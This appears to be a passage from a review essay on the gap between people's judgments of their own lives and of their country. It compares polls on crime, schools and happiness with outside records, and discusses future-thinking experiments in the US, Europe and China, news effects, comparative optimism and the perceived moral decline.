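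Gallup's other national question, whether crime is a serious problem, can't be settled with crime statistics, because they don't determine how much crime is too much. A country can have too much even after a steep fall. In October 2025, 49% called crime in the country extremely or very serious, and 12% said the same of crime in their area. Ratings of how safe a city is are also hard to check. Asher observes that five of the six cities Americans consider least safe are heading for their lowest murder rates in at least 60 years. This doesn't prove the ratings wrong, because a city can reach its own record low and still be more dangerous than other cities. His comparison with recorded violent crime in 2025 is stronger evidence against the ratings, because people's ranking of the cities bears little resemblance to the ranking in the police data.

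### Schools

In August 2026, 32% of American adults were satisfied with the quality of education in the country's schools, the lowest share since Gallup began asking in 1999 (Gallup, 2026). Among parents of schoolchildren, 66% were satisfied with their own oldest child's education. Both questions offer the same four answers, from "completely satisfied" to "completely dissatisfied", so different answer scales cannot explain the gap.

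Comparing parents with all adults mixes two groups, but this makes little difference to the gap. In 2025, 74% of parents were satisfied with their own child's education and 39% with the nation's (EdSurge, 2025). Gallup's *K-12 Education Satisfaction in U.S. Ties Record Low* reports 76% and 41% for 2023. The gap among parents was 35 points in both years, and parents were only about five points more satisfied with the nation's schools than adults in general.

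As with marriages, the two judgments are in tension, because if most parents are right to be satisfied with their own child's school, most schools are presumably satisfactory. Jack Schneider, who directs a centre for education policy at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told the Associated Press that people who rate the nation's schools are commenting on "98,999 schools that they haven't set foot in" (Fortune, 2026). Most of what they know about those schools comes from the news and politicians.

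Parents could also be wrong about their own child's school. Most have seen only a few schools from the inside, some chose the one their child attends, and they may count what they teach at home as part of their child's education. Both judgments may also be right, if the system serves a third of children badly. Brenan (2026), in *Satisfaction With K-12 Education Hits New Low*, interprets the gap as concern about the national system more than about one's own child's school, but this interpretation doesn't establish which judgment is accurate.

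Judgments of schools can be checked against test scores, which give the pessimists some support. National scores have fallen since the pandemic, especially in reading, according to *Americans' satisfaction with schools is at a low point, new Gallup poll shows* (Gecker, 2026). Satisfaction with the nation's schools fell over the same period, from 51% in 2019 to 32% in 2026. Parents' satisfaction with their own child's education fell nearly as far, from 82% to 66%. In the Federal Reserve's series, by contrast, judgments of the national economy fell sharply while judgments of household finances barely moved.

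It is uncertain how much parents noticed. Gallup interviewed only 233 parents in 2026, with a margin of error of 8 points, so the drop in their satisfaction from 74% the year before could be chance. The size of the declines also depends on the starting year. Measured from 2018 instead of 2019, parents' satisfaction fell by 5 points and satisfaction with the nation's schools by 11.

The public is right that school results have worsened, but much of the movement in the national rating cannot come from changes in schooling. The rating rose from 36% in 2000 to 53% in 2004, far faster than a system of that size could plausibly improve. The recent decline has been steeper among Democrats, whose satisfaction has dropped by about 19 points since Donald Trump's second term began, compared with about 6 among Republicans, Gecker reports. When Gallup asked dissatisfied people for their reasons in August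 2026, 25% mentioned neglect of basic subjects and 17% said that the quality was poor or better in other countries. Test scores can help check these complaints, but they are of little use for checking those of the 10% who objected to government interference or the 8% who complained of indoctrination, down from 19% a year earlier.

### How many people are happy

The cleanest test is to ask people to estimate a number that others have already measured. In its *Perils of Perception* survey, Ipsos asked people in many countries what share of their compatriots had described themselves as "very happy" or "rather happy" in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. Our World in Data's *Collective pessimism and our inability to guess the happiness of others* (2017) compares the average guess in each country with the actual share.

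People guessed too low in every country. The largest error was in South Korea, where the average guess was 24% and the real share was 90%. The highest average guess was 60%, in Canada and Norway, and the lowest real share was 69%, in Hungary, so the average guess was at least nine points too low everywhere.

This comparison avoids the weaknesses of the others. Respondents guess how other people answered a question with fixed choices, so the guess and the actual result use the same standard. A respondent who thinks that the courts are failing or that a suffering minority deserves more attention also has no reason to lower the guess.

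The usual objection is that people overstate their own happiness in surveys, so the guesses are nearer the truth than the self-reports. Our World in Data replies that people would then have to misreport their own happiness while assuming that others do not. This is persuasive because respondents were asked what others had said. A Korean who called herself happy out of politeness should expect her neighbours to have done the same. The reply would be less persuasive if respondents ignored the wording and guessed how many people really are happy, as some probably did.

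*Collective pessimism* also cites evidence that friends' ratings of a person's happiness correlate with the person's own. This shows that self-reports contain real information, but it cannot rule out overstatement, because the correlation would be the same if everybody added one point to their own rating on a ten-point scale. The size of the Korean error answers the objection better. For 24% to be the true share of happy people, nearly three in four of the South Koreans who called themselves happy would have to be unhappy. Some overstatement is likely, but that much would make the self-reports almost worthless.

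Guessing habits may account for part of the error. People who don't know what share of their country is happy might guess about 50%, which would be too low wherever most people are happy. That could explain much of the underestimate in Canada and Norway. It cannot explain South Korea, where the average guess was 24%, even further from the truth than 50%. Presumably something South Koreans believe about their country lowered their guesses.

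Ritchie notes that people also consistently underestimate how many of their compatriots accept that the climate is changing and support action on it, and she cites research in which Americans underestimated support for climate policies by nearly half. In a survey she describes, people answered basic questions about global development, such as whether extreme poverty was rising or falling. Of those who got none right, 17% expected the world to be better off in the future, against 62% of those who got more than five right. On many measures of development the correct answer is that things have improved, so an optimist who knew nothing would score well by guessing, and the result may not show that knowledge reduces pessimism.

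### Sorting the cases

Whether a judgment turns out to be wrong depends more on the question asked than on its subject. Americans are mistaken about the yearly change in crime, for instance, but crime statistics cannot refute their view that crime is a serious problem.

| Societal judgment | Outside record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crime in the US rose over the past year (average of 69%, 2005–2024; 46% in November 2026) | Crime fell in nearly every year from 2005 to 2024, again in 2025, and on preliminary data in early 2026 | Wrong |
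| Few compatriots call themselves happy (average guess of 24% in South Korea) | 90% did | Wrong, though some overstate their happiness |
| Crime has worsened since before the pandemic | Homicide jumped in 2020 and has since fallen; aggravated assault in 2025 was above 2013–2015 | Partly right |
| The nation's schools are unsatisfactory (67% in August 2026) | Test scores have fallen since the pandemic, but most parents are satisfied with their own child's education | Partly right |
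| The national economy is not good (about three quarters in October 2025) | Output and pay up, prices up by about a quarter, unemployment slightly up | No adequate benchmark |
| Crime in the US is a very or extremely serious problem (49% in October 2025) | None for how much crime is serious | No adequate benchmark |

The two clear errors are both pessimistic, but these cases are not a random sample of what people believe about society. Writers on the optimism gap look for subjects where the record is good and the public is gloomy. If a country's citizens were complacent about a real decline, the gap there would be narrow, and few of these writers would have reason to study it. Agencies also keep their best records on things that are easy to count, such as burglaries and test results. Measures of how well courts work, or of how much say citizens have over their government, depend largely on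 expert ratings, which are themselves judgments of society.

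## Laboratory tasks on imagining one's own and one's country's future

People can tell a pollster that their country is going the wrong way without saying what they expect to happen to it, so psychologists ask people to name future events in their own lives and in their country. They call imagining events in the future of a group, usually one's nation, collective future thinking. The first experiments to compare it with thinking about one's own future appeared in 2018 and found an optimism gap much like the one in the polls. Later work has shown that the result depends on how researchers word the task and where the participants live.

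### How the event-fluency task works

Most of these studies use an event-fluency task, in which people list as many good and bad events as they can within a time limit. Clinical psychologists devised it in the 1990s to study how anxious and depressed people think about their own futures.

Deng, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2022), in *People from the U.S. and China think about their personal and collective future*, used a typical version of the task. Participants see one prompt at a time on a computer and type for 60 seconds before the program moves on. One prompt asks for things "you are personally excited about in the next week of your life". The 12 prompts cover every combination of subject (oneself or one's country), feeling (excited or worried) and period (the next week, year or decade).

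Two coders then go through the lists. They strike out nonsense, repeats and misplaced items, such as a personal exam listed as a national worry, and count what is left. Many researchers also calculate the proportion positive, which is the number of good events divided by the total number of good and bad events. A woman who lists six good and four bad events for her own life, and three good and six bad events for her country, scores 0.60 for herself and 0.33 for her country. A score of 0.5 means good and bad events came to mind equally easily.

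Psychologists call a score above 0.5 a positivity bias and a score below it a negativity bias. "Bias" here describes only the balance of the list, so a well-informed citizen would show a negativity bias if their country really did face more dangers than opportunities.

The wording of the prompts matters, as it does in polls. In one of their national prompts, Deng and colleagues asked for things that "your country may be worried about". A participant who is calm about inflation could list it because other people worry about it, so the prompt does not quite match the personal one. Other versions avoid this problem by prompting simply for positive or negative events.

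### Results in North America and Europe

In *Staying positive in a dystopian future*, Shrikanth, Szpunar and Szpunar (2018) ran the first five experiments, with 691 participants. Americans listed more things to be excited about than to worry about in their own futures, but the reverse for their country. The pattern held for the next week and for five to ten years ahead, among participants aged 20 to 69, across American party lines and in a Canadian sample.

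Later studies found much the same. In 2019, the 40 American students tested by Deng and colleagues listed on average 1.6 more good events than bad ones for themselves and 4.5 more bad events than good ones for the country, so most of the gap came from their answers about the country. Burnett, Peña and colleagues (2023) surveyed 434 Americans aged 18 to 81 in the summer and autumn of 2020 for *Personal and Collective Mental Time Travel Across the Adult Lifespan During COVID-19* and found them also more negative about their country than about themselves. According to the review of earlier work in Yao, Multhaup and Salter's *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought* (2025), participants in a French study listed more bad events than good ones for France's future.

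The British evidence comes from *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation* (Yamashiro, Liu and Zhang, 2022). The researchers tested 912 people in Britain and the United States between 26 March and 8 April 2020, as the first lockdowns began, and another 101, mostly British, in April 2022. Participants had one minute to list events for each of eight cues, which covered good and bad events in their own and their nation's past and future. Comparing the past with the future gives what the researchers call an implicit trajectory. If people list mostly good events for the nation's past and mostly bad ones for its future, their lists imply decline, whether or not they would say the nation is declining.

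| Proportion of listed events that were positive | Own past | Own future | Country's past | Country's future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2020 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Britons, 2020 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Both, 2022 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Participants did not show the usual optimism about their own future. Their personal lists leaned slightly negative in 2020 and did not differ significantly from an even balance of positive and negative in 2022. The pandemic is the likely reason, since the 912 participants in the first study mentioned it directly at least 950 times. There was still an optimism gap because the lists for the country's future were even more negative, so a gap in this task does not require people to be optimistic about their own future.

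Yamashiro and colleagues also found that people whose own lives seemed to be getting worse were hardly more likely than others to see the nation as getting worse. The correlation between personal and national trajectories was 0.08 in 2020 and 0.16 in 2022. The 2022 figure could be due to chance, given the small sample.

This correlation is probably weak partly because of noise. Each score rests on only about five or six events, and a trajectory is the difference between two scores, so a couple of forgotten events can reverse it. Even people's scores for their own past and their own future correlated at only 0.11. The true correlation between personal and national outlook may be higher than 0.08, but these data are not enough to estimate how much higher.

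The 2022 study also bears on whether question order widens the gap in Gallup's polls. Yamashiro and colleagues gave one group all the national cues first and another all the personal cues first, and detected no difference in the balance of good and bad events. But the groups had only 27 and 24 members, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

### Lists made without asking for hopes and worries

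In a study published in 2020, the psychologists William Hirst and Meymune Topçu used a different task, letting Americans list whatever events they liked and asking afterwards whether each was good or bad. They report in *Scripts, Agents, and Interpretations* that participants rated 39% of the events they imagined for the nation's future as negative, compared with about half of the events they remembered from its past, so the lists implied progress, if anything.

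Yao and colleagues obtained a similar result on a larger scale. In the summer of 2022 they gave 862 Americans four minutes to list events that they imagined would happen in the nation's future. Participants then separately rated how positive and how negative each event was. An event counted as good if its positive rating was higher, bad if its negative rating was higher, and neutral if the two were equal. About half of the Americans' future events were good, and the rest were bad or neutral.

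The wording may matter so much because excitement and worry are poor opposites. People can worry about a war they think unlikely, but excitement usually requires some expectation that the event will happen. "Excited" also suits a holiday better than a fall in unemployment, so the word may make it harder to think of good news for a country. A prompt that asks only for events avoids both problems.

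These results weaken the claim that Americans think mainly of bad things when they imagine their country's future. But Yao and colleagues asked only about the country, so the results do not show that the optimism gap disappears. If the same open prompt had produced personal lists that were 70% positive, the gap would still be 20 points.

The same study shows that whether people seem to expect decline can depend on which question about the past a researcher asks. Yao and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three such questions. Among Americans, 66% of the events were good when they listed events that had brought the nation about, 52% when they listed events that every American should remember, and 28% when they listed events from the past year and from ten or more years ago. About half of the future events were good in all three groups. These Americans therefore saw decline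 when the future was compared with the nation's founding, but progress when it was compared with the nation's general past.

Age made a smaller difference. Among Americans and Chinese together, people over 60 rated 71% of future national events as good, compared with 66% for people aged 20 to 39. Older people were a little more hopeful about their nations, contrary to the stereotype that they think everything is getting worse.

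### The Chinese exception

Like the Malaysians and Singaporeans in the Ipsos survey, Chinese participants in psychologists' studies have shown little or no gap. In summer 2019, Deng and colleagues gave the 12-prompt task to 38 students at Hubei University in Wuhan. The students listed about as many hopes as worries, both for China and for themselves. Deng and colleagues had predicted the result for China but had expected the students to be optimistic about their own lives.

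In studies with open prompts, Chinese participants imagined more positive than negative events in their country's future. *What Lies Ahead of Us* (Mert, Hou and Wang, 2021) reported that they anticipated more positive national events than Americans and Turks did. In August and September 2022, Yao and colleagues gave 686 people in mainland China the same task as their American sample. They rated between 88% and 92% of the events they imagined for China's future as good, depending on which question about the past they had answered first.

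The closest comparison of personal and national futures is Wang, Mert and colleagues' *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future* (2026). They recruited 226 students at Peking University and 220 adults through a website, and randomly assigned each person to imagine either their own future or China's. Participants described one event for next week, one for next year and one for 10 to 15 years ahead, and rated the emotional tone of each from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

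| Average rating | Next week | Next year | In 10–15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own future | 4.84 | 5.40 | 5.36 |
| Students, China's future | 4.83 | 5.31 | 5.67 |
| Adults, own future | 5.38 | 5.87 | 5.74 |
| Adults, China's future | 5.22 | 5.52 | 5.79 |

Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between ratings of personal and national futures in either sample. Averaged over the three periods, the students rated China's future 0.07 points above their own, and the adults rated it 0.15 points below.

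The instructions may have helped to close the gap, because participants had to choose events that were plausible given their own or their country's plans. Governments plan space launches and railway openings but seldom plan recessions, so this requirement probably kept some bad events off the national lists. Wang and colleagues had no American group, so it is unclear whether Americans would also have shown a smaller gap under the same rules.

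No study covered here found the American pattern in China, and whenever researchers gave both groups the same task, the Chinese participants were more hopeful about their country than the Americans were. Psychologists have proposed several explanations.

One explanation is that Chinese people identify more closely with their country. *Self-Positivity Bias Strong in US, Absent in China*, a short account of the study by Deng and colleagues, suggests that people who feel tied to a larger group see its future and their own as related. In the study by Mert and colleagues, Chinese participants also had higher collective self-esteem, meaning they thought more highly of the groups they belonged to. This explanation fits the most consistent Chinese finding, that people imagine their own future and their country's as similar. Both futures were balanced in Deng and colleagues' study, and both were positive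 in Wang and colleagues'.

News coverage is another possible explanation. Wang and colleagues note that Chinese news outlets, especially official ones, tend to frame stories positively and reassure people when events are uncertain. That could explain why people in China expect good things for the country, but it does less to explain why the Wuhan students, unlike the Americans, listed no more hopes than worries for their own lives.

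People in China may also be reluctant to criticise their country in a questionnaire. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues asked each participant about only one of the two futures, since someone who has to rate both may feel that rating their country lower than themselves looks disloyal. The researchers acknowledge that this reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it, because a person who answers only about China can still censor the answer.

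The earlier results give mixed evidence on whether Chinese participants were reluctant to name problems. The Wuhan students listed plenty of worries for China when a prompt told them to, which is evidence against reluctance. When Yao and colleagues left people free to omit bad events, Chinese participants mostly omitted them, as reluctant people would. But American lists also became more positive under the open prompt, which suggests that wording accounts for part of the change in both countries.

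Timing could also matter. Wang and colleagues collected their data between summer and winter 2020, when Chinese news outlets were focusing on the country's early success against COVID-19. That coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because the Wuhan students had shown no gap in 2019, before the pandemic, and the Chinese participants in 2022 were very positive. However, the newest of these data are more than four years old, and Chinese expectations may have changed since.

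Deng and colleagues also suggested that Chinese people list good and bad events more evenly because they are more used to dialectical thinking, the habit of accepting contradictions and expecting change. Yao and colleagues tested this with a questionnaire, on which Chinese participants scored 3.85 on a seven-point scale and Americans scored 3.06. Within the Chinese sample, however, people with higher scores listed slightly fewer good events and slightly more bad ones for China's future. Dialectical thinking might help explain balanced lists like those from Wuhan, but it cannot explain lists in which nine events in ten are good.

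### Closeness to the group and control over events

If identifying with one's country matters in China, it should also matter elsewhere, and for groups other than nations. Berntsen and Rubin tested this in three studies, reported in *Collectives Closer to the Self Are Anticipated to Have a Brighter Future* (2024). In one, 299 people imagined future events for their country and their family, and rated how central each group was to their identity. The more central the group, the brighter the future they imagined for it. In another, 310 people chose one group that was highly central to them and one that was barely central. They rated the central group's future as more positive than negative, but not the other group's.

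On this account, no sharp boundary separates thinking about oneself from thinking about one's country, and the optimism gap is related to comparative optimism, the tendency to expect better outcomes for oneself than for the average person. Americans also seem to favour smaller groups they belong to. *Self-Positivity Bias Strong in US, Absent in China* cites a study in which Americans credited their own state with a much larger part in the nation's history than people from other states did.

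Closeness to a group explains only part of the national pattern. Distance removed the positive lean but did not produce a negative one, yet in several of the American studies bad national events clearly outnumbered good ones. The direction of cause is also unclear. People may feel close to a group because they expect it to do well, and they may come to identify less with their country if they think it is in trouble.

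Newer work bears more directly on cause. *Autobiographical Memory and Its Role in Collective Cognition* (Szpunar, 2026), presented at a psychology conference in Barcelona in May 2026, describes four studies of neighbourhoods, workplaces and nations. People's memories of tangible experiences with a group strengthened their identification with it and made them more optimistic about its future. If that result holds up, people with few first-hand memories of their country as a country should be gloomier about it than people with many.

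A related idea is that people expect better things where they feel in control. Most people can influence their own careers but can do very little about the national debt. De Vries and Hoffmann use the same idea to explain Europeans' anxiety.

The American evidence gives this idea some support. In a study by Berntsen and Rubin with 306 participants, people with a greater sense of personal agency imagined a more positive future for their country. Agency, closeness and the belief that morals are declining each explained some of the differences between people that the other two did not. In Topçu and Hirst's 2020 study, the more a participant thought that America as a nation had caused past events, the more positively they imagined its future.

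Comparisons between countries fit less well with the idea that a sense of control raises expectations. Hirst and Topçu point out that in Mert and colleagues' research, Americans rated their country's influence over its future higher than Chinese or Turkish participants rated theirs, yet the Chinese were the most hopeful. Wang and colleagues measured control by asking participants how far they themselves (or their country), someone else (or another country) and uncontrollable circumstances might cause each event, then subtracting the last two ratings from the first. Participants felt about as much control over their own futures as they thought China had over its future. Among students imagining China's future, those who thought China had more control expected better events, with a correlation of 0.31. The other three groups showed almost no relation. A sense of control may raise people's expectations,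 but it does not account for the difference between Chinese and American lists.

### Trying to shift the pessimism with examples

Peña and Rajaram (2025), in *Do Emotional and Social Primers Change the Pessimism in Collective Future Thinking*, tested whether Americans' pessimism about their country comes simply from whatever is on their minds, in which case a few cheerful examples should reduce it. They ran four experiments with students at Stony Brook University in New York. Students usually first spent two minutes rating examples of things they might report in the main task. The positive examples included a large fall in suicide rates, the negative ones included food shortages, and the neutral ones included the discovery of an Inca gold coin. Some students believed that the examples came from their peers. The students then spent five minutes listing worries about the future of the United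 States and five minutes listing things they were excited about.

Worries outnumbered hopes in all four experiments, whatever examples the students had seen. The largest experiment, with 498 students, gave these averages:

| Examples seen first | Worries listed | Hopes listed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.54 | 4.80 | 0.74 |
| Positive | 6.46 | 5.44 | 1.02 |
| Negative | 6.23 | 4.93 | 1.30 |

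The differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance. Positive examples helped students think of more events of both kinds than neutral ones did, but did not change the balance between the two kinds. Peña and Rajaram also cite French research in which first remembering good or bad national events did not change the pessimism, and an unpublished study in which people who worked with a partner produced lists that were even more negative than those of people working alone.

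These results count against the simplest version of the idea that bad national events are easier to retrieve, because reading positive examples should have made good events easier to retrieve too. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure to news, which two minutes of reading can hardly undo. The experiments excluded students who rated the positive examples as neutral or negative. This removed 44 people from the largest study, possibly including some of the most pessimistic.

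In the table, students given neutral examples listed about seven worries for every six hopes. That pessimism is too mild to call "dystopian", the word in the title of Shrikanth and colleagues' paper. Students who worry about their country can also readily name good things that might happen to it.

### What a list of events can and cannot show

The event-fluency task measures which events come to mind within a few minutes, and these are loosely related to people's opinions. In the 2020 study by Yamashiro and colleagues, the proportion of good events in a person's list for the nation's future correlated at 0.33 with how hopeful they said they were about that future, and at −0.22 with the belief that the nation was declining. In the smaller 2022 study, the correlations were 0.47 and −0.32. Many people with gloomy lists still described themselves as hopeful.

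Personal and national lists may differ partly because people draw on different material for each. Hirst and Topçu point out that most cultures supply a standard outline of a life, with a job, a marriage and children, and that most of the events in it are happy. A young person asked about the future can list the next few steps. Nations have no such outline, and when people recall a nation's history they mostly mention wars and political conflicts. On this view, someone could fill a national list with wars without having judged whether one is likely.

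Events are also harder to sort into good and bad for nations than for individuals. Hirst and Topçu ask how to score the Second World War, which contained both defeats and victories. Americans who lived through the war tend to see the bombing of Hiroshima as positive, while those born later see it as negative. Imagined events present the same difficulty, since one participant might list the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities as a disaster and another as a success.

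The lists also leave out how likely people think the events are, as Yamashiro and colleagues stress. Suppose a man lists five national worries that he considers 5% likely each and two hopes that he considers 80% likely each. His proportion positive is 0.29, which looks deeply pessimistic. Yet on average he expects 1.6 of the good events to happen and only 0.25 of the bad ones. People often judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily, so the lists may shape their expectations, but the task does not measure this. The task also does not weight events by importance, so a new national park counts as much as a nuclear war.

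For the same reasons, the task cannot show whether anyone is right. To find out, researchers would have to ask how probable each event is and check later which events happened. A forecast of a single quantity is easier to check. Scatolon, Galdi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the perception of present economic inequality*, asked 600 Italians in two studies to choose the pie chart that best showed how wealth was divided between rich and poor in Italy today, ten years ago and ten years from now. Participants underestimated present inequality, but their expectation that it would grow roughly matched the actual trend.

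The underestimate of inequality is the less reliable of the two results. Seven of the nine charts showed a more equal Italy than the real one and only one showed a less equal Italy, so even random choices would have produced too low an estimate, though they would not have produced a rising trend. These Italians were pessimistic about where their country was heading, and on this question they were roughly right.

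## Studies of why the two judgments differ

To learn why people judge their own lives more favourably than their country, researchers have to compare people who differ in something, such as the news they read, and see which judgment also differs. Polls and lists of imagined events cannot show the cause. Researchers have proposed five main explanations. People may know their own lives at first hand but their country mostly from the news. They may expect better luck for themselves than for others. They may forget the bad parts of the past faster than the good parts. They may give careless or partisan answers to questions about the country. Or they may judge the country correctly and have grown used to private lives that are getting worse.

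### First-hand knowledge and the news

People know their own wages, health and marriages firsthand, but they learn about national unemployment or the courts mostly from journalists and politicians. If journalists and politicians dwell on what goes wrong, people will think worse of the country without thinking worse of their own lives. Economic journalists do seem to dwell on bad news. In *Negative economic news gets more coverage in newspapers than positive news* (2020), the Dutch communication scientist Alyt Damstra used automated analysis on 127,120 articles that eight newspapers published between 2002 and 2015, and found that bad economic developments received far more coverage than good ones.

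If this explanation is right, people's own fortunes should have little effect on how they judge society. *Impersonal Influence*, a book by the political scientist Diana Mutz, reviews research on a related question, how personal experience affects political views. In the studies it covers, changes in a family's finances had little effect on how people voted or rated the government, and people who had lost their jobs were hardly more likely than others to support policies meant to relieve such distress. Political scientists say that people "morselize" their experience, treating a lost job as a private misfortune rather than as part of a national problem. This habit would help explain why Americans' ratings of their own lives and of the nation were almost unrelated in the 1959 ladder survey.

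News can also connect personal and national judgments. Mutz (1994), in *Contextualizing Personal Experience*, found that heavy coverage of unemployment made people more likely to generalise from their own experience to the country's. A man who loses his job during a run of stories about layoffs learns that many others have lost theirs. Bad news may therefore narrow the gap among people who are in trouble themselves.

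If the explanation is right, news should also change societal judgments but not personal ones. In *Taking it personal or national*, Damstra, Boukes and Vliegenthart (2021) tested this in the Netherlands with a panel survey and an experiment. In early 2015 coders rated the tone of 5,630 economic news items from −2 (completely negative) to 2 (completely positive). The researchers surveyed 3,240 people three times, eight weeks apart, and used the ratings and how often each person reported using each outlet to estimate the tone of the news that person had seen. Respondents rated how the national economy and their own household's finances had changed over the past year and would change over the next, from 0 (much worse) to 10 (much better).

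People whose outlets had carried more positive news became more positive about the national economy, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier answers. Their ratings of their own finances did not change with the news. In the 2018 experiment, 1,452 people from the same group each read one article reporting that economic growth or inflation had improved or worsened since the previous year. The table shows how much the news in the experiment and people's own experiences in the panel shifted each rating.

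| Points on the 0–10 scale | National economy | Own finances |
|---|---|---|
| Read good news instead of bad news (experiment) | +0.32 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Got a pay rise, a promotion or a new job (panel) | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.31 |
| Lost a job or took a pay cut (panel) | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.32 |
| Had trouble paying bills or cut spending (panel) | −0.17 | −0.27 |

Gains and losses at work changed people's views of their own finances but barely changed their views of the country, while the article did the reverse. Only money trouble affected both views.

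The article had a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Years of coverage could have a larger one, but the experiment can't show that. It also can't show whether good news raised the ratings or bad news lowered them, because the comparison had no group that read neither. *Negative economic news gets more coverage in newspapers than positive news* reports that in Damstra's 2015 survey, negative coverage made people gloomier about the economy and positive coverage had no effect.

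These Dutch respondents did not show the usual optimism gap. They rated change in the national economy more favourably than change in their own finances, on average 5.01 against 4.32 in 2015 and 6.92 against 5.74 in 2018. The Dutch economy was recovering, and the average tone of the news in 2015 was slightly positive. Many respondents were also around retirement age, when household income seldom rises much. On this evidence, people who learn about the country from the news are not always pessimistic about it, and the direction of the gap depends on whether the national news is good or bad.

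News seems to influence some judgments more than others. Boukes, Damstra and Vliegenthart (2021) studied this with content analysis and a three-wave panel in *Media Effects Across Time and Subject*. They found that more positive news improved people's views of the national economy and their expectations, but did not change their views of their own finances or of the past. News should therefore matter more when pollsters ask where the country is heading than when they ask how its past year went.

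Studies from outside the Netherlands cover longer periods. Mastrorocco and Minale (2018), in *News Media and Crime Perceptions*, used the fact that digital television reached different parts of Italy at different times. As people gained new channels, they watched less of the older ones, which carried a lot of crime news, and became less concerned about crime. The effect came mainly from people aged 50 and over. In the United States, Boydstun, Highton and Linn (2017) found that consumer sentiment follows the tone of economic news even after controlling for a large set of economic indicators. They interpret this as a direct effect of the news. Their finding is weaker evidence than the Dutch experiment, because journalists and households may both have noticed economic changes that the indicators missed.

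Pessimists may also choose gloomier news, as *I Knew It, the World is Falling Apart!* proposes. This could explain some of the link between news and outlook in ordinary surveys, but it cannot explain the result of the Dutch experiment, which assigned articles at random. It is also unlikely to explain the Italian result, because viewers did not choose when the new signal arrived.

People's judgments also get worse as the subject gets further from home. Our World in Data's *Optimism and Pessimism* (2018) shows that in most countries surveyed, people rated their local environment better than their country's and their country's better than the world's. This pattern fits the information explanation, but it could also arise because people in clean towns know that other towns are dirty.

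### Comparative optimism

Psychologists have found a similar gap in studies that did not ask about countries. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked 258 students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them and bad events less likely. *Exploring the Causes of Comparative Optimism* (Shepperd, Carroll and colleagues, 2002) reviews two decades of later research and lists car accidents, divorce, alcoholism and cancer among the events for which the pattern holds.

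For rare events, some comparative optimism may be accurate, because most of a group, though not all of it, can have below-average risk. Suppose ten people in a hundred have a 41% chance of getting a disease and the other ninety have a 1% chance. The average is 5%, so the ninety would be right to say that their risk is below average. If they all tick "slightly below" and the ten tick "far above", the average answer will still look optimistic.

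The term "optimism" can mislead when people are wrong. Shepperd and colleagues conclude that people mainly overestimate other people's risk and are less wrong about their own. They describe an experiment in which researchers told some participants the average person's true risk and others a figure 50% too low or too high. Those given the low figure lowered their estimates of their own risk, but not below the false average, so their comparative optimism disappeared. They seem to have had some idea of their own risk and a poorer one of other people's. South Koreans' very low guesses about their compatriots' happiness look like the same kind of error.

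People's estimates about their own lives can also be too optimistic. Our World in Data gives two examples that the neuroscientist Tali Sharot popularized. Most newlyweds would deny that they might divorce, although about 40% of British marriages end in divorce, and most smokers underestimate their risk of cancer.

In *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, Kruger and Burrus (2004) offer an explanation of this optimism that doesn't depend on a wish to feel better than others. When people compare their chances with the average person's, they think mainly about their own chances and too little about other people's. Someone who will probably own a car concludes that they are more likely than average to own one, forgetting that most other people will too. Someone who will probably never go blind concludes that their risk is unusually low. This produces optimism about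 common good events and rare bad ones.

The same habit should make people pessimistic about rare good events and common bad ones, and in two studies Kruger and Burrus found that it did. People thought they were less likely than average to have rare good luck and more likely to have common misfortunes. A general wish to feel better off than others would not produce this pessimism.

This account does not apply easily to polls. People can neglect the average person only when a single question asks them to compare themselves with that person. Pollsters usually ask about the respondent's own life and about the country separately, and the second question directs attention to the country. The error that Shepperd and colleagues describe applies better to polls, because someone who overestimates other people's risks will also be too pessimistic when asked only about other people.

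Comparative optimism is also too steady to explain much of the change in the gap over time. Shepperd and colleagues call it pervasive and persistent, while the gap in Gallup's polls has widened and narrowed sharply. Comparative optimism could still account for a steady part of the gap on questions about other people's lives, such as their marriages or their children's schools. It explains less about judgments of courts, debt or government, which are not about the average person's chances.

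### Memory and the belief in moral decline

Many judgments about society are about change, so they depend on how people picture the past. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) studied one such judgment, the belief that people are less kind, honest and good than they used to be. They collected 177 survey questions asked of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, a majority said that morality had declined. But when pollsters asked about the present, for example whether people had treated the respondent with respect the day before, answers hardly changed over the decades.

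Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the belief that people are becoming less moral to two biases. People hear more about strangers' bad acts than their good ones, partly because of the news, so the present looks bad. Bad events also fade from memory, or lose their emotional force, faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was.

A made-up example shows how the two work together. Each year a woman hears of four good acts and six bad ones by strangers. Her impression of a year is the number of good acts minus the number of bad ones, so her impression of the present is 4 − 6 = −2. Fifteen years later she has forgotten a quarter of the good acts and half of the bad ones, so her impression of that earlier year is 3 − 3 = 0. Strangers seem to have become worse, although nothing has changed. Among her friends she hears of eight good acts and two bad ones a year. Her impression of them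 is 8 − 2 = 6 for the present and 6 − 1 = 5 for the earlier year, so they seem to have improved.

Mastroianni and Gilbert tested the prediction about friends by asking 283 Americans to rate people in general and the people they dealt with in daily life, as each group was in 2005 and in 2020. The table gives the average change on a seven-point scale.

| Change in rated morality, 2005 to 2020 | People in general | Respondent's own circle |
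|---|---|---|
| The same individuals at both dates | −0.15 | +0.23 |
| Younger people in 2020 compared with older people in 2005 | −0.44 | −0.23 |

Respondents thought that the individuals they knew had become better people, while individuals in general had become worse. Different answer scales cannot explain this optimism gap in judgments of change, because the questions used the same scale. Respondents saw some decline in their own circles when younger people replaced older ones, though less than in the population at large.

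Other explanations would fit the result for friends. People drop acquaintances who treat them badly, so the ones they still know after 15 years have been selected for good treatment in a way that strangers have not. Mastroianni and Gilbert say that their mechanism is at best one of many reasons for the difference.

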